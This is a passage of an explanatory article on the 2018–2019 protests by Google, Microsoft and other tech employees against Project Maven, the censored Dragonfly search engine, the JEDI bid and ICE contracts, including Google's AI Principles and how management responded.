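# The tech worker protests of 2018 and 2019 over military and government contracts

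## Why Google employees refused to work on Project Maven

In the tech worker protests of 2018 and 2019, employees of large American technology companies tried to stop their employers from doing certain work for governments. The first large campaign, which the others took as their model, opposed Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google employees later opposed a censored search engine for China, and employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce opposed contracts with the US Army, the immigration agencies and the police. Most of the campaigns began with an open letter to management, and those of 2018 became known by the slogan and hashtag Tech Won't Build It.

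The refusal had its roots in the weeks after Donald Trump's election in November 2016. Trump had promised a registry of Muslims and faster deportations, and both would need software. On 13 December 2016, the day before several technology executives met the president-elect at Trump Tower, a group of tech employees published the Never Again pledge. Its signers promised not to build any database that identified people by race, religion or national origin. The name alluded to the punch-card machines that IBM had supplied to Nazi Germany. Ben Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* counts 1,300 signatures in the first 48 hours and nearly 3,000 when the organisers closed the list after eight days. It remained vague how signers would keep the promise, with options ranging from whistleblowing and resigning to destroying data sets.

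A union organiser and a software engineer founded the Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer group, in 2014. After the 2016 election, its members helped security guards and cafeteria staff on Silicon Valley campuses to unionise. The group told engineers that they were workers too, and could also act together to put pressure on management. In January 2017, about seventy people joined its protest outside Palantir, a data analytics company whose software US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was already using in raids and deportations.

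Google's culture was unusually well suited to employee protest. According to *Three Years of Misery Inside Google* (Tiku, 2019), its founders wanted staff to feel "obligated to dissent" and gave them ways to do it: thousands of mailing lists, an employees-only social network, a tool called Memegen for making and voting on satirical images, and a weekly all-hands meeting, TGIF, where anyone could challenge executives. In return, employees kept company business confidential. When more than two thousand of them walked out in January 2017 over Trump's travel ban, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke at the rally, but staff and management were on opposite sides over Maven.

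### What Maven's software did

The Pentagon's drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch, so Maven's first task was to have software review some of it. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, was the first press account of Google's part in the project, published on 6 March 2018. It reported that the Pentagon wanted to detect objects automatically in as many as 38 categories, and that the system also let it track individuals as they came and went from different places. The software flags a vehicle, a building or a person, and a human analyst decides what the image means. Citing people familiar with the partly classified programme, the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the algorithms helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select targets or order strikes.

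Maven could contribute to killing through the analysts who used it. An analyst who knows which cars stop at a house, and when, can tell a commander who probably lives there, and the commander can order a strike based on that information. According to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), the Pentagon had announced in 2017 that intelligence analysts had already used Maven for drone strikes against Islamic State.

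Google had won its share of the work in September 2017 through a Virginia company called ECS Federal, which kept Google's name out of public view. Google's code probably played no part in those early strikes. According to an internal timeline in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Air Force analysts started testing Google's tools only in June 2018. The employees objected to what the software would probably do once it worked.

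### From internal objections to an open letter

The fullest account of the campaign comes from an organiser known by the pseudonym "Kim", whom Tarnoff interviewed in June 2018. Kim was a partisan and remains anonymous, but Kowitt (2019) interviewed 32 current and former employees for *Inside Google's Civil War* and reported several of the same episodes.

According to Kim, employees began objecting in September 2017, as soon as Google had signed the contract. Staff from the cloud business, the communications team and the research groups Google Brain and DeepMind raised their concerns through official channels and with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. The human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed these concerns. Kim is the only source for the dismissal, but Kowitt also found that several senior engineers had raised the matter internally before most of the company knew about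 it.

According to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), a separate group of engineers in the cloud division went further early in 2018 and refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's systems from other networks and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, said that Google would postpone the feature. Another Bloomberg source said only that the engineers had reduced its scope. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and in the Gulf Times version of the story, current and former employees describe their boycott as a catalyst for the protest over Maven.

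In late February, the opponents of Maven gave up on official channels and described the project in a post on Google's internal social network. Greene replied that the project's purpose was strictly non-offensive, and many employees contradicted her in the comments. The employees who wrote the post then helped draft a letter to Pichai. Kim recalled that it drew about a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day.

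Management faced the staff at an all-hands meeting, which Kim dates to the day after the letter appeared and Kowitt to March. Both describe the same exchange. A woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice she had, beyond the question session, to explain why the project was wrong. Kim recalls that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered, "Letting you ask that question is the voice that you have." Kim conceded that few companies would have allowed the question, but most of the audience took the answer to mean that they could speak and management would decide. Kim counted five or six hundred new signatures to the letter that day and another thousand the next.

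### The letter's argument

Global News printed the letter in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. The letter opens with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and the case that follows has several steps, some stronger than others.

The signers describe the work as a customised surveillance engine that detects vehicles and other objects, tracks their motion and gives the results to the Defense Department. Greene had given assurances that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and would not launch weapons. The signers reply that this excludes only a narrow set of direct uses. After delivery, the military would decide how to use the technology, whatever Google had said it was for, and could easily use it to assist in those same tasks.

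The signers held Google responsible for how its technology was used, even if the military made the decisions: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." On this view, whoever builds a tool is responsible for its foreseeable uses, even if somebody else gives the order. The signers also did not accept Microsoft's and Amazon's participation as a justification. They wrote that Google was a special case because of its past, its motto "Don't be evil" and the billions of people whose lives its products touched. They saw those people's trust at stake, along with the company's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

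The employees therefore demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

The step about control is the strongest, and Google never really answered it. The step from responsibility to refusal is weaker. The signers call help with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes" unacceptable, but they do not argue that American drone strikes are wrong. A reader who thinks the strikes are justified can accept the whole argument about shared responsibility and still conclude that Google should do the work. The second demand also goes well beyond the case against Maven. The signers did not define "warfare technology", which would presumably include a system for shooting down incoming missiles.

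The appeal to users' trust is about whether a company with users in nearly every country should equip the armed forces of one of them, so it does not depend on a judgment about drone strikes. This argument was persuasive inside Google. Employees told Kowitt that management's talk of supporting "our" military did not always convince a global workforce, and Kim said that many supporters of the campaign came from regions where American forces had done great damage.

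### Management's reply, and what the contract was worth

Google defended the work as harmless and small. A spokesperson said in March that the software "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". In April the company added that it supplied only open-source object recognition software available to any Google Cloud customer, that the aim was to save lives, and that the technology spared people highly tedious work. Greene told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

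The term "non-offensive" fairly described what the software did, which was to label objects such as trucks, but it poorly described the software's purpose. A label that helps an analyst find a target contributes to an attack, even if a human reviews it first. Human review matters to a different worry, that machines will choose whom to kill. Better labels might also prevent some mistaken strikes, which is one way to read Google's claim about saving lives, but the company published nothing that would let its employees judge whether Maven had that effect.

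Management also held three special two-hour meetings, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. Kowitt briefly mentions them as town halls on the ethics of AI, and the other details here come from Kim. In the first hour, employees discussed the matter in small groups and were expressly invited to voice unpopular opinions. Kim believed that executives were hoping some employees would speak up for the contract. The second hour was for open questions. One woman who had worked at Google for thirteen years told the executives that for the first time she did not trust them. According to Kim, the executives kept saying that ethics is hard, that they were drafting principles, and that the business could not wait until the principles were ready.

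In mid-April, Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon's Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) contradicted the claim that Maven was a small, self-contained job. It quoted a senior defence official who called Maven a "pathfinder" for later collaboration. It also disclosed that Google was pursuing the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a planned Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and that company leaders had hidden this from their staff.

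On 31 May The Intercept followed with internal emails from September 2017, in which Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew, and called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud. The leaked timeline also included a visit by Google engineers to a drone base to meet the analysts who would use the product, and continual work with the military to improve it, including its user interface.

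Kim called management's earlier statements "lies". The documents support the charge on two points. Google was tailoring a product to its customer, and it saw Maven as a way into further business. The documents are less clear about the money. The Intercept read the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, but Black's wording, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", could also describe the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. But even the $15 million was well above the figure Greene had given her staff.

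### How the protest put pressure on management

About 3,100 people had signed the letter when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) made it public on 4 April. In mid-May, Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) reported more than 4,000 signatures, while Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*, a summary of Gizmodo's reporting, gave nearly 4,000. Tarnoff's introduction to the interview and Kowitt's article both give nearly 5,000. The counts differ mostly because the list was still growing. Even the highest is about a twentieth of the roughly 100,000 employees at Google and its parent company in 2019, and Google maintained that its activists were a small but vocal group.

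Who signed mattered more than how many people did, and Shane and Wakabayashi found dozens of senior engineers on the list. The list also had a practical use. According to Kim, everyone who signed received updates inviting them to join further parts of the campaign.

One such group made sure that a question about Maven came up at every weekly all-hands meeting. According to Kim, employees submitted the questions and voted them up the queue, so executives had to defend the contract in front of the whole company every week. Others made memes mocking the project or, as Kowitt reports, handed out stickers. Kowitt confirms the weekly questions and the memes, but only Kim reports that the memes often targeted the leadership directly and that management began using them to gauge discontent.

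Leaks broke the understanding that Google's staff could say anything as long as they said it inside the company. Executives had feared such leaks. In September 2017 emails, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that a story about Google and AI weapons would be "red meat to the media". Each leak also gave employees facts their managers had withheld, and Kim thought the resulting loss of trust hurt the leadership as much as anything the organisers did.

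Some support came from outside Google. In April the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition asking Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to stay out of Pentagon work. It had only 199 signatures at the end of the month, according to Eaves (2018) in *Tech workers revolt*. But it helped answer the argument that a competitor would take the contract if Google refused it, because it suggested that the competitor's engineers might object too.

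The academics' open letter of May had more authority. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had both testified before the United Nations on autonomous weapons, wrote it with Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google employee. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reports more than 90 signers on the day of release. The Intercept (2018) reports over 700 by 1 June, and the Software Ethics Casebook, a teaching resource, reports more than a thousand.

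These scholars supplied the premise that the employees had left out. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018) reproduces their text, in which they tie Maven to "signature strikes". In these strikes, the military attacks people because they look like militants in long-range footage, without knowing of anything they have done. The scholars noted that the legality of such strikes was in dispute and that more accurate image analysis would not solve the problem. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to weaken or drop human review, leaving only a short step to drones that kill on their own. Nothing in Google's contract could confirm or refute this prediction about military behaviour.

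Employees then began to resign. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) repeats Gizmodo's mid-May figure of "about a dozen", while Tarnoff's introduction to the interview gives "dozens" without a breakdown. The lower figure is better supported because reporters at several outlets used it at the time, although some people may have left later. Maven was not always the only reason. Privacy International's summary also mentions concerns about diversity at Google and anger at its sponsorship of a conservative political conference. One person who left told Gizmodo of realising that "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, told Kowitt that the project was "such a betrayal".

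A dozen resignations meant little lost labour for a company of Google's size, and nobody went on strike. Tarnoff attributes the employees' leverage to the labour market. Skilled engineers were expensive to hire and train, and they could usually find another job easily. Management therefore had to treat open discontent as a warning that employees might leave or work with less energy, and that candidates might turn down offers. Even a signature was a mild threat, and each resignation made that threat more believable. Some employees used the same leverage by refusing to interview job candidates, which they called "interview strikes".

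The defence official who spoke to Defense One also described the dissent inside Google as "baggage" that made the company a less attractive partner.

Employees have this kind of power only while engineers are scarce and staff are free to organise. Laura Nolan made this point eight years later in Beatrice Nolan's *Fortune* article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), saying that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position and that Google had shut down many of the internal forums where the Maven campaign had grown.

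### The decision not to renew

On Friday 1 June 2018, the day after the leaked emails appeared, Greene told the cloud division that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired. The organisers had not expected this, and Kim said some were already becoming discouraged.

Accounts differ on why management gave way. Greene said that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) likewise wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. Pichai played this down later in the year, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who actually worked on building AI. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since employees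 from Google's AI groups had been among the first to object. Greene's explanation deserves more weight, because she gave it to her own staff on the day of the announcement and it did not make management look good.

Google also conceded less than the signers had demanded. They had asked it to cancel Maven immediately, but it worked on the project until March 2019, and The Intercept (2019) reported that another vendor then took its place. They had also asked it to promise never to build warfare technology, but on 1 June it did not commit to refusing other military contracts for AI. Its AI Principles, published six days later, set out what it would and would not build.

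## Google's written principles and the dispute over Dragonfly

On 7 June 2018 Pichai published the AI Principles, which listed seven objectives for AI and four kinds of application that Google promised not to build. Employees had asked the company to leave the business of war altogether, but management proposed to keep working for governments, including their armed forces, and to rule out the worst uses in writing. In Google's announcement, Pichai called the rules "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

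This position is defensible. A company that refuses every military customer also refuses to help with veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and engineers can learn from a published rule what a project may turn into before they join it. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) conceded the premise of the employees' letter, that Google "can not control all downstream uses" of its technology. She proposed choosing contracts by a known standard. But such a standard works only if it is clear enough to settle disputes over contracts, and if somebody applies it even when that costs the company money.

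### What the principles ruled out

The seven objectives were that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses that fit the principles. They were aims to weigh against each other. Under the last one, Google said it would consider how close a technology was to a harmful use, whether others already offered it, how large its effect would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom one.

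Each of the four exclusions depends on a phrase open to interpretation, although they look firmer. Google would not build technology likely to cause "overall harm", but where it saw a material risk, it would still go ahead if it judged that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The clause rules out no particular product.

The exclusion that mattered most to the Maven protesters covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" such injury. It is unclear whether this condition applies to weapons or only to the other technologies. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, took it to apply to weapons and objected that nobody could tell which weapons Google meant. On that reading, Google could perhaps build a system for shooting down missiles, because the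 system's main purpose is not to injure anyone. In his closing remarks, Pichai wrote without qualification that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons", which favours the stricter reading that all weapons were excluded.

"Principal purpose" is a generous test for anything that is not itself a weapon. Software that recognises vehicles, for example, has many uses, few of which have injury as their main purpose. The word "implementation" makes the test stricter because it refers to how a customer uses a general tool. "Directly facilitate" does not specify how many human decisions may come between the product and the injury. Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford, noted that a rule about injury to people would still allow cyberattacks, as well as autonomous weapons aimed at buildings, as Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* reported.

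Google also excluded surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Both phrases depend on agreement among states that often does not exist. A government that watches its own citizens closely can point to many others that do the same. The human rights clause also applies only to a technology's purpose, so a product that harmed people's rights as a side effect might be allowed.

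Pichai said Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help the armed forces. An undated version of Google's *AI Principles* ends with a warning that the list of exclusions "may evolve", and in 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons.

### Applying the text to Maven

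Google wrote the principles in response to Maven, so the project's footage analysis is a good test of their wording. A defender of the contract can say that the software's principal purpose was to label objects in video, which Greene called "low-res object identification". The defender can add that the software did not "directly" facilitate injury, because several human decisions lay between a label and a strike, and that it violated no accepted norm, because states disagree about drone surveillance.

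An opponent can argue from the word "implementation", because the Pentagon was putting the software into a drone programme that carried out strikes, and finding people and vehicles is part of carrying them out. Google's list of considerations also counts against the contract, because the work was close to a harmful use and partly custom-made. Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* quotes internal emails in which an employee on the project wrote that the company would try to provide a "Google-earth-like" surveillance system. The two readings differ over whether to judge the software alone or the operation it serves, and the text leaves this unclear.

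Google's conduct also left unclear whether Maven complied with its AI principles. The company told Bloomberg that it would not have bid for Maven if the principles had existed earlier, yet Greene announced that Google would complete the existing contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles". Writing for Amnesty International, Abdul Rahim (2018) argued in *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles* that if Maven broke the principles, Google had no excuse for not cancelling it immediately, and if it did not, the principles had fundamental loopholes. Greene responded to calls for cancellation by saying that "Google Cloud honors its contracts". That is a reason to finish the work, but it does not explain how work that Google would no longer bid for could be consistent with its principles.

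Peter Asaro, who had co-written the academics' letter against Maven, called the weapons pledge "really strong" in remarks that appear in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He also praised the commitments on bias, privacy and accountability. His objection concerned surveillance. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked, pointing out that standards differ widely around the world and that states still argue about espionage, mass surveillance and drones. He told Gizmodo that, depending on how one read the clause, Maven raised issues that should have led Google to reject it.

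Because the principles are worded so loosely, their effect depends largely on who interprets them. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought most of them were well considered but wanted independent and transparent review. Google instead planned an internal board, according to Bloomberg's source, and would build the principles into its existing product reviews. Employees were divided. One called the text "a hollow PR statement" and another called it a good start.

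Management was also asking for trust when its credibility was low. The day after the principles appeared, Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million she had given as Maven's value was wrong. In an email that Bloomberg News saw, she said she had not corrected the figure earlier because the correction would have leaked and led to more press coverage.

### The withdrawal from JEDI

On 8 October 2018, Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. Its statement, reported in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, gave two reasons. Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications that it did not have.

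It is hard to tell how much Google gave up by following its principles, because it might well have lost the contract anyway. It lacked the certificates for sensitive data that Amazon and Microsoft already had. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, adds that Google disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company. In Silicon Republic's *No return to JEDI as Google walks away*, Google says it would have offered to do parts of the work if several vendors could have shared it.

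These reasons are connected. A company that bids for portions of a contract can avoid tasks its rules forbid more easily than a sole supplier can. Employees were also partly responsible for the certification gap, since the engineers who refused to build the "air gap" had held up a feature that such certificates often require. So the principles probably contributed to Google's decision on JEDI, but that decision does not show that Google would give up a contract it expected to win. Detrick also reported that some people asked how the principles could rule out a Pentagon cloud while Google went on building a censored search engine for China.

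### Dragonfly

Dragonfly was a censored search engine that Google planned to launch in China. Google had run a censored search service there from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew, citing censorship and the hacking of activists' Gmail accounts. Pichai and a few other executives began to discuss a return in 2016, and engineers joined the work early the next year. The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018) made the project public on 1 August, less than two months after Google published its AI Principles.

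Dragonfly was a phone app. Engineers compiled a list of thousands of websites that China's national firewall blocks, including Wikipedia and the BBC, so that the app would drop them from its results. A second blacklist covered search terms, some of which would return no results. According to The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018), the terms included "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize", and staff of a Chinese joint-venture partner could have added more. The prototype also tied each user's searches to a phone number. With the data centres on the Chinese mainland, the security agencies could have found out who had searched for what.

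Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* relies on four people who worked on the project, three of them anonymous. They said executives avoided taking notes at important meetings and warned staff that they could lose their jobs for discussing Dragonfly with outsiders.

The fourth was Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at Google, whose job from January 2017 was to produce the privacy review that every new product needs. Zunger said that Scott Beaumont, the head of Google's China operations, wanted the review to be a formality. According to Zunger, when Beaumont heard that the reviewers planned to ask how safe the system was from hackers and whether users would control their data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

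The reviewers finished their report anyway. They concluded that Google would become part of the state's system of policing and surveillance, and that challenging government demands legally would be difficult or impossible in China, unlike in Europe or North America. Zunger expected to present these findings to Pichai, but the meeting took place in late June 2017 without him or the security team, and nobody had told them about it. He thought this was deliberate. The other three sources supported his account of Beaumont, who did not respond to The Intercept. Zunger did not oppose every form of the project and still hoped that Google could offer people in China something valuable.

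His experience is directly relevant to the AI Principles, although it came a year before them. Google meant to enforce the principles through its product reviews, and an executive had been able to exclude the reviewers from discussions of Dragonfly.

### The August letter and Poulson's resignation

In August about 1,400 employees signed a letter to management, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest* prints in full. Some of the Maven organisers helped to write and circulate it. The signers did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly, and wrote that they were discussing the substance elsewhere. They made four demands about how the company takes decisions:

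- an ethics review structure that includes rank-and-file employees;
- ombudspeople, with staff having a meaningful say in their selection;
- enough transparency for each employee to make an ethical choice about what to work on;
- published "ethical test cases", beginning with assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air gap under the AI Principles.

Google employees argued in a letter that "the Principles alone are not enough", because management had decided on Dragonfly in secret and had continued it after publishing the principles. Employees could not object to a project they did not know existed, or check whether it followed the principles, so the argument holds even if Dragonfly complied with every clause. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes the email that accompanied the letter, in which two employees wrote that fighting one dubious project after another amounted to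 "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The letter later gathered more than 1,700 signatures, according to *Google employees are quitting over the company's secretive China search project* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

It was debatable whether Dragonfly broke the principles, as it had been with Maven. Critics cited the clause on human rights, and Data Center Dynamics wrote that the project would probably breach three of the four exclusions. A defender could answer that the product's purpose was search, and that censorship was a condition of operating legally in China. Google had also promised, in its objective on social benefit, to respect "cultural, social, and legal norms in the countries where we operate". In October Pichai argued that Google could answer "well over 99 percent" of queries. But the share of queries answered is a poor measure when the censored ones are about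 human rights and protest, and the link to phone numbers would have affected every search.

Jack Poulson, a research scientist who worked on the accuracy of Google's search, heard a version of this defence in person from Jeff Dean, the head of AI research. Poulson had resigned in mid-August after a company-wide meeting produced no real answer on Dragonfly. In an essay for The Intercept (2018), he recounts that he and his colleagues had found parts of the project in Google's source code, including a blacklist and the phone-number link, which supports the anonymous accounts of the design. On Poulson's second-to-last evening at the company, Dean argued to him that Google would censor few queries and compared Chinese surveillance to the secret warrants that American courts issue in intelligence cases. Zunger's reviewers had already given a reason to doubt this comparison, since they expected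 that Google could hardly challenge the Chinese authorities legally.

Poulson told The Intercept (2018) that Dragonfly violated the AI Principles and that other governments would use Google's concessions to China to demand the same. Colleagues had urged him to stay because management might still change course, but he thought resigning before management decided gave him a better chance of influencing the decision. He estimated that he was one of about five people to leave over Dragonfly by mid-September, and he was surprised at "how little solidarity" there was. His departure probably had more effect outside Google than inside it. He wrote to the Senate before a September hearing at which Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, said he was "not clear on the contours" of the project.

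### The public letter

On 1 November 2018, more than 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment (Segarra, 2018, *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*). They were angry about a $90 million exit package for an executive facing an accusation that Google had found credible, and a week later the company ended forced arbitration of harassment and assault claims (Conger and Wakabayashi, 2018, *Google Overhauls Sexual Misconduct Policy After Employee Walkout*).

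The organisers against Dragonfly had first tried to negotiate inside the company. On 27 November they published a letter under their own names, the same day Amnesty International protested outside Google offices in several countries. The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* counted 445 signers by the next afternoon, including 36 managers and 70 senior engineers. That was less than a third of the August total, but these signers had made their names public.

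This time they demanded that Google cancel the project. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product* reproduces the letter, in which the signers say that their opposition "is not about China" and that they object to any technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable. Like Poulson, they warned that one concession would make it harder to refuse others. Google replied that its work on search was "exploratory" and not close to a launch.

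The reply is hard to reconcile with what staff on the project had heard. The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* reports that about 300 people had worked on Dragonfly, most of them full-time, and that their managers had told them to prepare for a launch between January and April 2019.

### How Dragonfly ended

The project had stalled before any of these protests. Google needed approval from Beijing, and its staff understood that the trade war between the United States and China had slowed the talks. In December 2018 Caesar Sengupta, one of the executives in charge, reminded the team that managers had said in July they could not make much progress for the time being. But in July Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, had also told engineers to have the product ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". The trade war therefore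 explains why Dragonfly had not launched, but not why Google broke up the team.

*Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation*, published by The Intercept in December 2018, gives the best account of Dragonfly's break-up. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, the country's largest search engine. Dragonfly's engineers had been collecting those searches to learn what people in China looked for and to work out which results to block. Company rules required the privacy staff to review such use of search data, but they learned of it only from The Intercept's reporting in August. After the privacy staff confronted the executives responsible, the engineers lost access to the data. They had to use searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as Malaysia and the United States instead, but those searches were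 too different to be of much use. Managers then moved several groups of engineers to other work.

This account rests on two anonymous sources, but it is specific, and Sengupta's message confirms that people were leaving the project. It suggests that an ordinary procedural rule did more to stop Dragonfly than the AI Principles, which nobody in these accounts says Google applied. But the rule had no effect until the privacy team learned from the leak what was happening.

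The leak also drew criticism from politicians and human rights groups. Six senators criticised the project in August, sixteen members of Congress wrote to Pichai in September, and Vice President Mike Pence demanded in October that Google end it. Fourteen human rights organisations had condemned it by then. In December, rights groups complained in a further letter, published by Hong Kong Free Press (2018), that Google had not addressed their concerns. That month Pichai told Congress that "right now" there were no plans to launch. The Intercept's sources thought that the leaks and the internal and public outcry had forced executives to shelve the project, at least for a while.

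The effect of the staff letters cannot be separated from that of the rest of this pressure. Harding (2019), in *Google Has 'Terminated' Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, concludes that employees and public opinion "strongly nudged" the decision. This is plausible but rests mainly on the order of events. The case that disclosure mattered is stronger. One Google source said Beaumont had wanted most people to find out about Dragonfly on the day it launched, so that nobody would have time to resist.

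Some employees did not believe the work had stopped. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that they had been watching the project's code and had found about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February together. About 100 people were also still assigned to its budget. Google called the report "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot. The figures fit a project that was winding down at least as well as one that was continuing. The monthly number of changes had ranged from about 150 to 500 since August 2017, so December was at the top of the range and January and February were towards the bottom. Managers had also told staff to finish what they were doing before they moved. The Intercept knew of six employees who had quit since December, partly over Dragonfly and how management had handled it.

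At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 July 2019, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for public policy, was asked whether Google had abandoned Dragonfly. He answered, "Yes, we have terminated that", according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Google said this was not new because it had stated in March that no such work was under way. When BuzzFeed News asked whether "terminated" meant that Google would never launch a censored search app in China, a spokesperson repeated that the company had no plans to do so.

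## Why Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce kept their government contracts

When Google announced on 1 June 2018 that it would let its Maven contract lapse, the Trump administration was separating thousands of children from parents who had crossed the Mexican border illegally. The policy behind the separations, called "zero tolerance", was a growing scandal. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border, and ICE detains and deports people inside the country. Both agencies bought software from large technology companies. Within four weeks of Google's announcement, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had written to their chief executives to object.

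The Maven campaign at Google gave employees at the three companies a model. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* prints the Microsoft letter, which repeats almost word for word one of the Maven demands, that the company "draft, publicize, and enforce" a policy on the work it would refuse. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, but Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce kept their government contracts.

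### Microsoft's contracts with ICE

Microsoft's $19.4 million contract moved some of ICE's computing to Azure, the company's cloud service. In a January 2018 blog post, Microsoft said it was "proud" of the work and that Azure could help ICE "accelerate facial recognition and identification". A tweet about the post spread quickly in mid-June, when family separations were dominating the news.

On 19 June employees sent an open letter to Satya Nadella, the chief executive. They asked Microsoft to cancel the contract immediately, refuse clients who violate international human rights law, and commit to transparency and review of its government contracts. More than 500 employees had signed by late July, according to Free Press' *Advocacy Groups Representing More Than 7 Million People Turn Up Pressure*, and campaign groups had collected another 300,000 signatures from the public. International Business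 Times reported that an employee handed Nadella both lists on a USB stick during a question session at headquarters.

Nadella replied to staff on the evening of 19 June, in an email that Axios' *Under fire, Microsoft CEO calls child separation policy "abhorrent"* (2018) reproduces. He called the separations "cruel and abusive" and wrote that Microsoft had no project connected with them. ICE was using Azure for "legacy mail, calendar, messaging and document management workloads". Jason Zander, the vice president in charge of Azure, told employees that the work involved no AI or facial recognition.

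These assurances and the January post could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The post described what Azure could do for ICE, and in July Microsoft said it had confirmed that ICE was not using the contract for facial recognition. Employees outside the project had to rely on the company's statement.

Even if the assurances were accurate, they did not address the employees' main objection, which was to the customer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already said that the company was "not aware" of anyone using Azure to separate families. The signers answered that Microsoft was still "providing the technical undergirding" for an agency that enforced an inhumane policy. They had a point, since an agency that detains and deports people needs messages and files to work. But it also needs electricity, and the signers offered no way to tell which suppliers share the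 blame. Their proposed rule on human rights law would also have required someone at Microsoft to decide which governments were violating it. Maven's opponents had an easier case to make because Google was tailoring a product to the task they objected to.

BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* reports that Microsoft kept the HoloLens contract. But the developer Mat Marquis cancelled his own contract with Microsoft, and the artist Jer Thorp pulled out of a talk at one of its events.

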